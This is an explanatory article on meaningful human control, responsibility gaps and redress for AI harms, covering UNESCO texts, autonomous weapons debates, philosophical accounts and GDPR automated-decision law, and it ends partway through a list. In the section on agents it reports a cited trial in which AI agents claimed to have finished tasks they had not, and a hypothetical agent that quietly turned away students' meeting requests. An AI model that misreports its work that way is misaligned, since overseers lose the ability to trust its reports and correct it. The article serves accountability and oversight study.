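# Meaningful Human Control, Legal Responsibility and Redress for Harm Caused by AI Systems

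## The principle that a person must always answer for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that process data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Banks, hospitals, employers, armies and government offices use them to make decisions about people, and some of those decisions do harm. Laws and international declarations mostly hold that a human being or an organisation, never the machine, must answer for that harm. This principle is usually accompanied by two others, that people must keep real control over what AI systems do, which diplomats and lawyers call "meaningful human control", and that anyone who suffers harm must be able to obtain redress. Redress means any remedy for the harm, such as an explanation, an apology, a reversed decision or money.

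In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank sends her details to an AI system made by another company. The system gives her a score of 31 out of 100, which is too low because it counted a debt she repaid years ago. A clerk at the bank sees the score without any reasons for it and confirms the refusal.

The software company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The woman is the affected person, though she never used the system and may not know it exists. The clerk's job is a simple example of human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system, review its outputs and can override or stop it.

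### What UNESCO's member states agreed

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) gave the principle its best-known international wording in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily. Under the Recommendation, "ultimate responsibility and accountability" always rests with natural or legal persons, and countries should not grant legal personality to AI systems. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company or a public body, that the law lets own property, sue and be sued. Legal personality is the status that makes this possible. Without legal personality, the scoring system can never owe the loan applicant anything, so she has to seek redress from the bank, the software company or somebody who works for them.

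The wording changed before adoption. In spring 2020, 24 independent experts wrote UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), and a public consultation then drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text into UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated September, which governments later amended.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted, November 2021 |
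|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Responsibility lies with "a natural or legal person" | "Ultimate" responsibility lies with "natural or legal persons" | Same as September 2020 |
| Handing responsibility to a machine | Responsibility "should not be delegated to an AI system" | Clause gone | Clause gone |
| Tracing responsibility to a person | "should always be possible" | "must always be possible" | "Member States should ensure that it is always possible" |
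| Harms that states should investigate and redress | Harms "caused to users" | Harms "caused to users" | Harms "caused through AI systems" |

The removal of the clause on delegation matters most for the principle. On a strict reading, the May wording would have stopped a bank from handing any responsibility to a machine. The adopted wording seems to let the bank delegate much of its decision-making, as long as a person is ultimately answerable. That reading fits another paragraph, in which governments accepted that people may choose to cede control to AI systems "in limited contexts" but said that, as a rule, nobody should cede decisions of life and death.

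The seemingly minor change to the last row probably helps the loan applicant more than any other change in the table. The user is the clerk, not the applicant, so under either draft a government could have argued that her loss fell outside the promise of redress. The adopted text removes that argument.

The September draft gave people a "right to be aware" of decisions based on algorithms. Negotiators later removed the language of rights from that passage, which then said only that people "should be fully informed". But they also added an option, absent from the draft's paragraph on transparency, to take a complaint to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

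Governments discussed the ban on legal personality again before adoption. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records strong consensus to keep it to uphold human oversight. Japan commented that the question should be left open, because there was no international consensus and it might become relevant. In *Legal personality & AI systems*, an online commenter on the May draft objected that a company is already a kind of artificial agent, and the law readily gives it personality.

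The Recommendation has no rule for choosing among the people who might answer for a system. It places responsibility on "AI actors" in proportion to their role, and UNESCO defines an AI actor as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, including programmers, companies and end-users. In the loan example, that includes the software company, its engineers, the bank and the clerk. A government could follow the Recommendation faithfully and the woman might still not know which of them to write to.

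The Law Society Gazette's *British AI plans require named ‘legal person’* (2022) reports that in July 2022 the British government proposed making developers and users of AI identify a legal person responsible for it and clarify the routes to redress. This wording suggests that the person would be named before anything goes wrong. Under UNESCO's wording, it is enough that somebody can trace responsibility to a person, which a court might do years after the event. Enforcement of the British plan was to be light. The government wanted existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, to interpret the principles, and encouraged them to consider guidance and voluntary measures.

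### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The demand for control has a separate history, which begins with weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, examined two official positions that were hard to reconcile. A defence minister had told the House of Lords in March 2013 that weapons systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

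The group Article 36 argued that a bare promise of human control would not rule out even a fully autonomous weapon, because somebody always sets some of the parameters of its mission. It therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

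The bank clerk's click is a positive action, so it meets one of the requirements. But the clerk's information is far from adequate, because a bare score contains nothing about the repaid debt. Whether the clerk is accountable depends on the bank's rules and on the law.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly, partly because it was vague. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining it and noted that people were already using it without the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it is unclear whether people are supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each strike. People also disagree about what counts as control. Some expect a human operator to make every critical decision. Others think that good design and reliable, predictable performance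 can be enough, with nobody approving each target. A bank could take the second view and argue that its managers control lending because they chose and tested the system, whatever the clerk does.

UNIDIR also reported an objection from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards for meaningful control. The standards may be too strict, or people may have been too relaxed about the weapons. UNIDIR suggested that the concept may not need a precise definition, because the laws of war already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". That reasoning is fair for treaties, whose meaning states and courts can work out over decades, but it is less helpful to a bank manager who has to design a clerk's screen.

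Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes how the term "meaningful human control" has since spread from weapons to automated driving and healthcare, where researchers build on two philosophical conditions called tracking and tracing. Its meaning has also changed. Article 36 wanted a person to start each attack, whereas Calvert's version is control that people can have even when nobody is operating the system.

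The campaign group Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, before diplomats took up the subject. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and they held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A later expert group finished its work in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), its report affirms the need for human control and judgment, although Russia, the United States and others secured weaker wording elsewhere in it. On 21 November the treaty's review conference allowed two more years to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding,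 as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explained.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement the coalition delivered to the expert group in March, welcomed a sentence in the draft under discussion under which nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. That sentence is close to the clause on delegation that UNESCO's experts had cut in 2020.

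### Blame, explanation and payment

Both debates depend heavily on the word "responsible", which can mean at least three things. A responsible person may deserve blame, may have to explain what happened, or may have to pay. UNESCO's Recommendation uses separate terms for these, "ethical responsibility", "accountability" and "liability", but it does not define them and sometimes treats them as interchangeable.

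Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. If the clerk had the woman's proof of repayment on the desk and confirmed the refusal anyway to get to lunch, the clerk deserves some blame. But the clerk may have had no such proof and no way to ask for it. If the manager also bought the system after the checks any careful bank would make, and the engineers tested it by the accepted methods of their trade but missed a rare error, it is hard to point to anyone who did wrong. One might still blame the manager, perhaps rightly, for a screen that shows no reasons. Yet if the screen had listed reasons that looked sound and included the old debt, the refusal would still have gone through.

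The bank may still have to explain the refusal, even if it was correct and nobody owes compensation. Its staff can look up the score and the time of the click, and ask the software company which data went into the result. Such an explanation requires records, which is why UNESCO ties accountability to audits and to the traceability of a system's workings.

A court can order a company to pay compensation from its own property, whatever its employees intended. Lawmakers can require the woman to prove carelessness or intent before she is compensated (fault liability), or let her claim without proving either (strict liability). If a country imposed strict liability on providers for wrong credit scores, the software company would owe her money even if no engineer had done anything blameworthy. Conversely, a clerk who deserves blame may have too little money to be worth suing. A company that pays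 promptly may also never have to explain what went wrong.

A parliament can pass a law that makes someone pay for harm, but it cannot make anyone deserve blame. Through UNESCO, governments agreed that "ethical responsibility and liability" should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors. They can carry out the part about liability as policy. The part about ethics is closer to a prediction, which could turn out false if a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers call this situation a responsibility gap.

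In the loan example, control depends on whether the bank gave the clerk enough time, information and authority to change the outcome, and whether clerks in that position do in fact catch mistakes. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the wrong refusal, in which of the three senses, and whether there is always such a person. Redress concerns whether the woman can find out about the old debt, get the decision reversed, and recover her losses from the refusal.

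## Philosophical arguments about control and responsibility

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap (The Irish Times, 2023). *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from a principle that few people would dispute, that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control. Control means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. This principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and so hands control to the operator. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

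Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. In one example, a lift in an office tower keeps adjusting its own program to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the program had changed since the sale, and the operator only switched the lift on. Some mistakes are also unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. A human supervisor cannot always step in, because some machines work too fast and others, such as a cancer-detection program for remote areas, are used because no expert is available. So nobody has enough control to be responsible. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that morality and the law would have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

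The weak premise is the one about prediction. The manufacturer cannot foresee that particular wait on that particular morning, but it can foresee that some passengers will have long waits. Matthias dismissed this reply because a statistic about how well most lifts run does not guarantee against errors, but a guarantee seems too much to ask. A brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand bursts cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which one. The cancer program is an even harder case for him, because its designers deliberately made it err towards telling healthy people they have cancer, since missing a cancer is worse. If they escape blame, it is probably because their choice was sensible, not because they had no control.

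The argument is also weaker for machines that stop learning before anyone uses them. If the software company in the loan example sells a fixed scoring system, it can test the system for as long as it likes. Part of the argument still holds, because testing may miss the repaid debt. Nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network (a program that stores what it has learned as numerical weights) what it has and has not learned.

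Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article that shares only its title with the Article 36 paper, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. On his view, nobody can fight a just war unless somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because the dead and their relatives are owed at least that much. He then looked for the responsible person:

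- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they disclosed the risk, or if the weapon's choices grew out of its own experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The officer who sent the aircraft accepted a risk, as an officer does who fires artillery that may land off target. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls, and the less fair the punishment.
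- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that would move us as human suffering does. Sparrow doubted that any machine would ever have it.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because it would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame. He thought armies should do without them, whereas Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

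Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison also helps his critics, because most people would hold a commander responsible for sending children into battle and would think her lack of control over them made it worse. Sparrow could answer that she is guilty of using children, but that this does not by itself make her guilty of each killing. Much of the later disagreement is about whether someone who is responsible for taking a risk is also responsible for the harm that results.

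He also considered having a person approve each attack as a remedy. He thought this would avoid the problem only until the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links forced people out of the decision. Even before then, a fighter pilot may have to rely on icons that a computer has already marked as friend or foe, much as the bank clerk has to rely on a bare score.

Matthias and Sparrow were mostly worried about blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, whose work *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys, distinguish four gaps. There is a culpability gap if everyone was careful and nobody deserves blame. There is a moral accountability gap if the people involved cannot explain their own decisions, as the clerk cannot explain the refusal. A public accountability gap would arise if the lender were a government agency whose officials could not account for the decision to citizens.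 There is an active responsibility gap if nobody at the bank or the software company thinks it is their job to look out for repaid debts. A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. For example, showing the clerk the reasons for the refusal would help the clerk explain it, but would not make anyone blameworthy.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to describe a kind of control that would prevent responsibility gaps. It adapts an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza of when a person is responsible for an everyday action. They argue that the process behind the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a man in trouble in the street and understand why she should help, yet be unable to leave the house. Her behaviour does not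 respond to the reason, so she is not to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into the conditions of tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Whether it does depends on what it would do if those reasons or facts were different. For example, a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs seemed to do so perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

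The bank has a good reason to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, and whether the woman still owes the money is relevant to that. She paid it off years ago, but her score is 31, the same as it would be if she still owed it, so the system does not track whether she has repaid. This does not quite show that the system fails the condition as a whole, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for imperfect systems and leave it to people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. One wrong score is compatible with a system that tracks well enough, but the same error for a thousand applicants might not be.

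Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her accountable for its effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who could not drive well when he crashed but was responsible earlier, when he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will deal with the moral questions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them is lazy or malicious, but none meets the condition, because no one has both kinds of understanding.

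The same thing could happen at the bank. The software engineers know that repaid debts can stay in the data for years, and assume the bank checks. The bank's manager accepts that she answers for refusals, and assumes the data is up to date. Suppose the data is perfect that year, so every score responds to the right facts. The system then meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition, and nobody would notice the failure until the data contained errors.

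In the reverse case, a manager learns that the system counts repaid debts and knows that applicants would rightly blame her. She wants the system to ignore those debts, but the software company will take a month to fix it. Her understanding satisfies the tracing condition, but the system still does not respond to her reasons. If she keeps using it during that month, the refusals trace back to her, as the crash traces back to the drunk driver.

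The tracing condition, as written, is rather easy to satisfy. It seems that one conscientious engineer who understands the system would be enough, even if nobody at the bank listened to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, but this is a stronger requirement than their definition.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can meet their tracking condition while being used to commit a crime, which is an awkward consequence of their account. If a commander, in order to win a battle, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, they consider the condition met because the weapon serves her purposes exactly. They also consider her plainly guilty of a crime. These judgments are consistent, because their account is of control and not of good conduct. But they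 raise the question of whose reasons a system has to track, and whether bad reasons are enough.

Herman Veluwenkamp, another philosopher, answers that the reasons must be normative, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action, rather than the motives people act on. A bank manager may sincerely believe that an old, repaid debt shows bad character. A system built to act on her belief responds to her motive, but the belief is not a good reason to refuse the loan. This answer leads him to a further difficulty, because on some moral theories, including utilitarianism, a good reason is a reason for everybody. If avoiding needless harm to the applicant is equally a reason for the manager, the engineer and the clerk, then a system that responds to it does not respond to any one of them in particular, and we cannot use tracking to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers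 to use tracing alone for that purpose.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that appealing to roles can rescue tracking. A lending manager has duties to applicants because she is the lending manager, so a system that tracks those duties tracks her reasons and nobody else's. This works fairly well for a bank, where people have job descriptions. It works less well for a system that a dozen companies assembled with no agreed division of duties, and Baum and colleagues concede that their answer restricts the account to cases where somebody occupies such a role.

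Engineers need something more concrete than "relevant reasons". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties to design for. One of their examples is hiring software that scores recorded video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicant gets an explanation of the scores. The properties carry over to the loan office without much strain:

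| Property | How the bank could lack it |
|---|---|
| People define where the system may be used, on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within those limits | Nobody has decided whether the system should score applicants whose records are out of date |
| The people and the system work with compatible pictures of the task | The clerk takes 31 to mean "unlikely to repay", but the calculation treats repaid debts as unpaid |
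| Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | The clerk may reverse a refusal but has no way to see that the debt was repaid |
| Every action of the system links to human decisions, made by people aware of their responsibility | Nobody can find out who chose to keep old debts in the data |

The property about authority and ability is probably the most useful, because it rules out a common arrangement in which a person merely signs off the software's recommendations and has authority without the ability to use it. If that person is blamed anyway, she becomes what some researchers call a moral crumple zone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but say that together they may not be enough, and that how much of each is sufficient depends on the setting. A bank can therefore use the list to find faults in a system, but not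 to prove that it has control.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Himmelreich (2019) argues that the case for a responsibility gap in warfare is unsound because it assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He thinks they do have that control, and that being in command can be enough to make a superior responsible. A commander can decide not to deploy the weapon, much as the bank's manager can refuse to use automatic scores. This seems right about the decision to use the machine. It is less clear that the argument covers a kind of harm that no reasonable manager would have thought of, since a manager can control whether the system runs without knowing what it may do, and Matthias required both control and knowledge.

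Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies the gap for a different reason. He argues that when blame is out of place, people can still demand an explanation or a change of behaviour. *The Accountability Horizon* describes his approach as corrective and forward-looking. Matthias himself allowed that a responsible person may simply be one who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, and the lift manufacturer can surely do that. This weakens the objection that Tigard closes the gap by stretching the meaning of "responsibility". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that much of the debate repeats an older one about how important resentment and similar attitudes are to responsibility. People who think resentment is essential will tend to see a gap where others see only a harm that somebody has to explain and repair.

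Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be bad, if one existed. Sparrow argued that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. This is a powerful argument about war, but an explanation and an apology might satisfy much of that entitlement without anyone being to blame. A more practical worry is that people who cannot be blamed will become careless. Compensation laws can partly address this by making carelessness expensive.

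The philosopher John Danaher goes further, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who makes them may feel guilty for years. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might reasonably be glad to leave the choice to a machine. Even if this argument holds for hospitals, it does not excuse the bank, because refusing the woman a loan was not a tragic choice. The data was wrong, and giving her the loan would not have made anyone else suffer.

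Hindriks and Veluwenkamp prefer to speak of control gaps. On their view, some harms are blameless, and where blame is appropriate it falls on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the more important question is whether the machine is as safe as it morally ought to be, and if it is not, there is a control gap. An advantage of this approach is that engineers can address the gap before anyone gets hurt. Baum and colleagues see the task the same way. But the approach mainly takes the designer's perspective. A scoring system with an acceptable error rate will still wrongly refuse some people, and telling them that the rate is acceptable is no remedy. Someone also has to decide what is acceptable, and the people who bear the errors may have no part in that decision.

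Matthias seems to have changed his emphasis since 2004. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This is a different kind of gap, in which someone is responsible but nobody can hold them accountable, and the arguments against Matthias's original claim do not close it.

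### Taking on responsibility by choice

For cases where nobody would otherwise be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person who takes a prestigious office should agree beforehand to answer for the weapon's actions, even if nothing but the agreement connects her to them. In return she gets the social standing of the office. The British plan to name a legal person for each AI system is based on a similar idea, though it does not rely on anyone's sense of honour.

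A promise probably cannot achieve all of this. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on anticipatory oversight, has asked whether people can take on responsibility simply by saying so, as a patient can permit an operation by saying so. He rejects the idea that an officer can make herself a proper target of blame and punishment in this way, but thinks she can make herself answerable, which means that she owes others an explanation and a justification. This seems right in the loan example. If the bank's head of lending announces that she will personally answer for every refusal, the woman may then fairly demand that she do so. But the announcement cannot make the head of lending guilty of an error that no careful person would have caught.

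Kiener has since argued that some people are answerable whether they volunteer or not, a view called strict moral answerability by analogy with strict liability, and Baum and colleagues build on it. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, which she lacks if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The manager could not have caught this particular error on the day, but months earlier she could have taken precautions against wrong refusals in general. That earlier opportunity is enough to make her owe the woman an answer, even if she took every precaution she should have.

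The reply is persuasive as long as the manager's role obliges her to guard against that type of harm, and people may disagree about how far a role extends. It also leaves an unusual problem, because several people may each be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues consider this manageable, since someone only has to decide who should answer first. The applicant may find it harder to manage, because the bank, the software company and the manager could all owe her a full explanation, and each could send her to the other two.

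### Limits set in advance for AI agents

All of these arguments become harder to apply when there is no single decision to examine. This can happen with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and websites, with little supervision of each step. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. If she checks every message, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at weekly totals, she may miss what the agent is doing. Over one week the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, but it mostly turns down students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have agreed to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

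They conclude that she has to exercise a good part of her control beforehand, and call this anticipatory oversight. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

1. the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict
2. what it may and may not do, including which data and contacts are off limits
3. the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to her students
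4. the conditions under which it must stop and ask her

The agent works within the agenda, she reviews what it did, and she revises the agenda. She still intervenes in individual cases, but mostly when one of the stopping conditions applies. The technology must let her express her reasons and their exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. It must also keep records she can read and put her revisions into effect quickly. Baum and colleagues accept that if current systems cannot meet these requirements, people should put off using agents for high-risk work.

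The scheme also helps sort out who must answer for what. If the leader wrote a careless agenda or never reviewed the records, she is at fault. If she did both properly and the agent ignored her limits, the provider must answer for the harm. If everything worked as it should and a student was still harmed, the leader owes the student an explanation, though not necessarily an apology. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

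This is a promising way to think about agents, but so far it is a philosophical proposal and not a tested method. The stopping conditions in the example could not have caught a problem that the leader had not thought of. She had never written down that students come first, and she found out that she cared about it only after a week of refusals, so students were turned away before the agenda was improved. The review also depends on accurate records, and Baum and colleagues cite a live trial in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. They also warn that agendas and reviews can become a formality that documents the agents' work without controlling it. Their account is limited to one person supervising one or more agents in a clear setting, and does not yet cover an organisation acting as the supervisor, which is how a bank would use them.

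Whether a real bank meets any of these conditions is partly a matter of fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about assisted cruise control, asking for data on whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to take over when necessary. Nobody can work out by argument alone whether a clerk with the reasons on the screen and ten minutes for each case would spot the repaid debt. But argument can show, without any data, that it is unfair to blame a clerk who had no means of discovering the error.

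## What the law requires of the human in a decision

Lawmakers mostly ask whether a person or a machine made the decision, and rarely whether a person had control in the philosophers' sense. If a machine made it, they impose extra duties. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this approach to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging anyone's behaviour solely by automated processing. A European directive of 1995 extended the idea to other automated decisions about individuals.

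### Article 22 of the GDPR

The current rule in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contracts, as when an office refuses a benefit. The GDPR does not define "similarly significant", but its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most online advertising does not qualify because its effects on people are too small.

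There are three exceptions. A company may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

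A human can therefore take part before or after the decision. If a clerk really takes part before the bank refuses the loan, Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does and the bank relies on the contract exception, it must have someone review the case if the applicant objects. Review on request is cheaper for the bank because it has to review only contested refusals.

Under guidelines issued by the EU's data protection regulators in 2017, a bank's decision can still count as "solely" automated even if somebody sits in front of the screen. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summed up the position in 2019, while EU law still applied there. Reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation, they must weigh it up and interpret it, and their involvement must not be "just a token gesture". According to Data Protection Report's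 *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO also said that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

The refusal in the loan example is probably a solely automated decision, even though a clerk confirmed it. The clerk may well have authority to reverse the refusal, but a bare score of 31 gives the clerk nothing to weigh or interpret.

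In July 2025 the Dutch regulator published more detailed guidance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. This helps the applicant more than a rule about the clerk's rank would, because her proof of repayment is one of those factors.

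### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on Article 22 closely resembles the loan example. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

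The answer came in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The judges took the conditions of Article 22 one at a time:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble allows a decision to "include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The judges held that this is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
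2. The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score without human help.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Since lenders draw "strongly" on the score, the judges held that the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

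The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The lender might have to, but generally could not, because it does not have the information. The applicant would not learn from either company why she was refused credit. To prevent this, the CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision when it plays a determining role in the granting of credit. It added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

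The argument about the gap in protection is persuasive, but the legal basis is less tidy, because SCHUFA's status depends on what lenders do with its scores. It was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A credit agency might therefore be making a decision when it sends a score to one bank but only giving advice when it sends the same score to a more careful bank. The judges also set no percentage for "strongly". Banks may follow low scores in almost all cases because their clerks are passive or because the scores are usually right.

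In the loan example, the effect of the ruling depends on who does the scoring. If the software company calculates scores on its own account, as SCHUFA does, and the bank refuses nearly everyone with a score of 31, the software company is taking automated decisions and needs one of the exceptions. If the bank runs the software itself, the gap in legal protection that concerned the judges does not arise, and the main question is whether the clerk's confirmation is a token gesture. In both cases the woman has another argument that does not depend on the clerk. A record that treats a repaid debt as unpaid breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

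### Drivers whose accounts were closed

Uber, unlike SCHUFA, had human reviewers when it closed the accounts of several drivers, most of them British, whom it suspected of fraud. It argued that these were human decisions because members of its risk team had examined each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023, concluding that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had given the drivers a hearing before closing their accounts. On the same day, the court also applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' pay at Ola, another ride-hailing company.

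The case matters mainly because the court expected Uber to show that the review was real. The drivers could not know what had happened in an office in another country, so a rule that made them prove the review was empty would have been almost useless to them. A bank in the same position would need to prove more than that a clerk clicked.

A later case against Uber does less to clarify where the boundary lies, but ignoring that boundary led to the second-largest GDPR fine so far. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, the board of the EU's national data protection regulators. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The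 French regulator, the CNIL, described a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026), so the case did not require a judgment on the quality of a human review. Uber has appealed and told reporters that it had ended the practices by 2022, as Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reported.

### The British test of "meaningful human involvement"

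Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A British bank may now fully automate its loan refusals, as long as it informs applicants and lets them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

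Unlike the EU regulation, the Act defines a solely automated decision, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The wording resembles the diplomats' "meaningful human control", but the consequences of falling short are lighter. If a clerk's involvement in a loan refusal is not meaningful, the bank can still refuse the loan by machine, but it has to provide the safeguards.

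The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, sets out what the regulator expects of a reviewer. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
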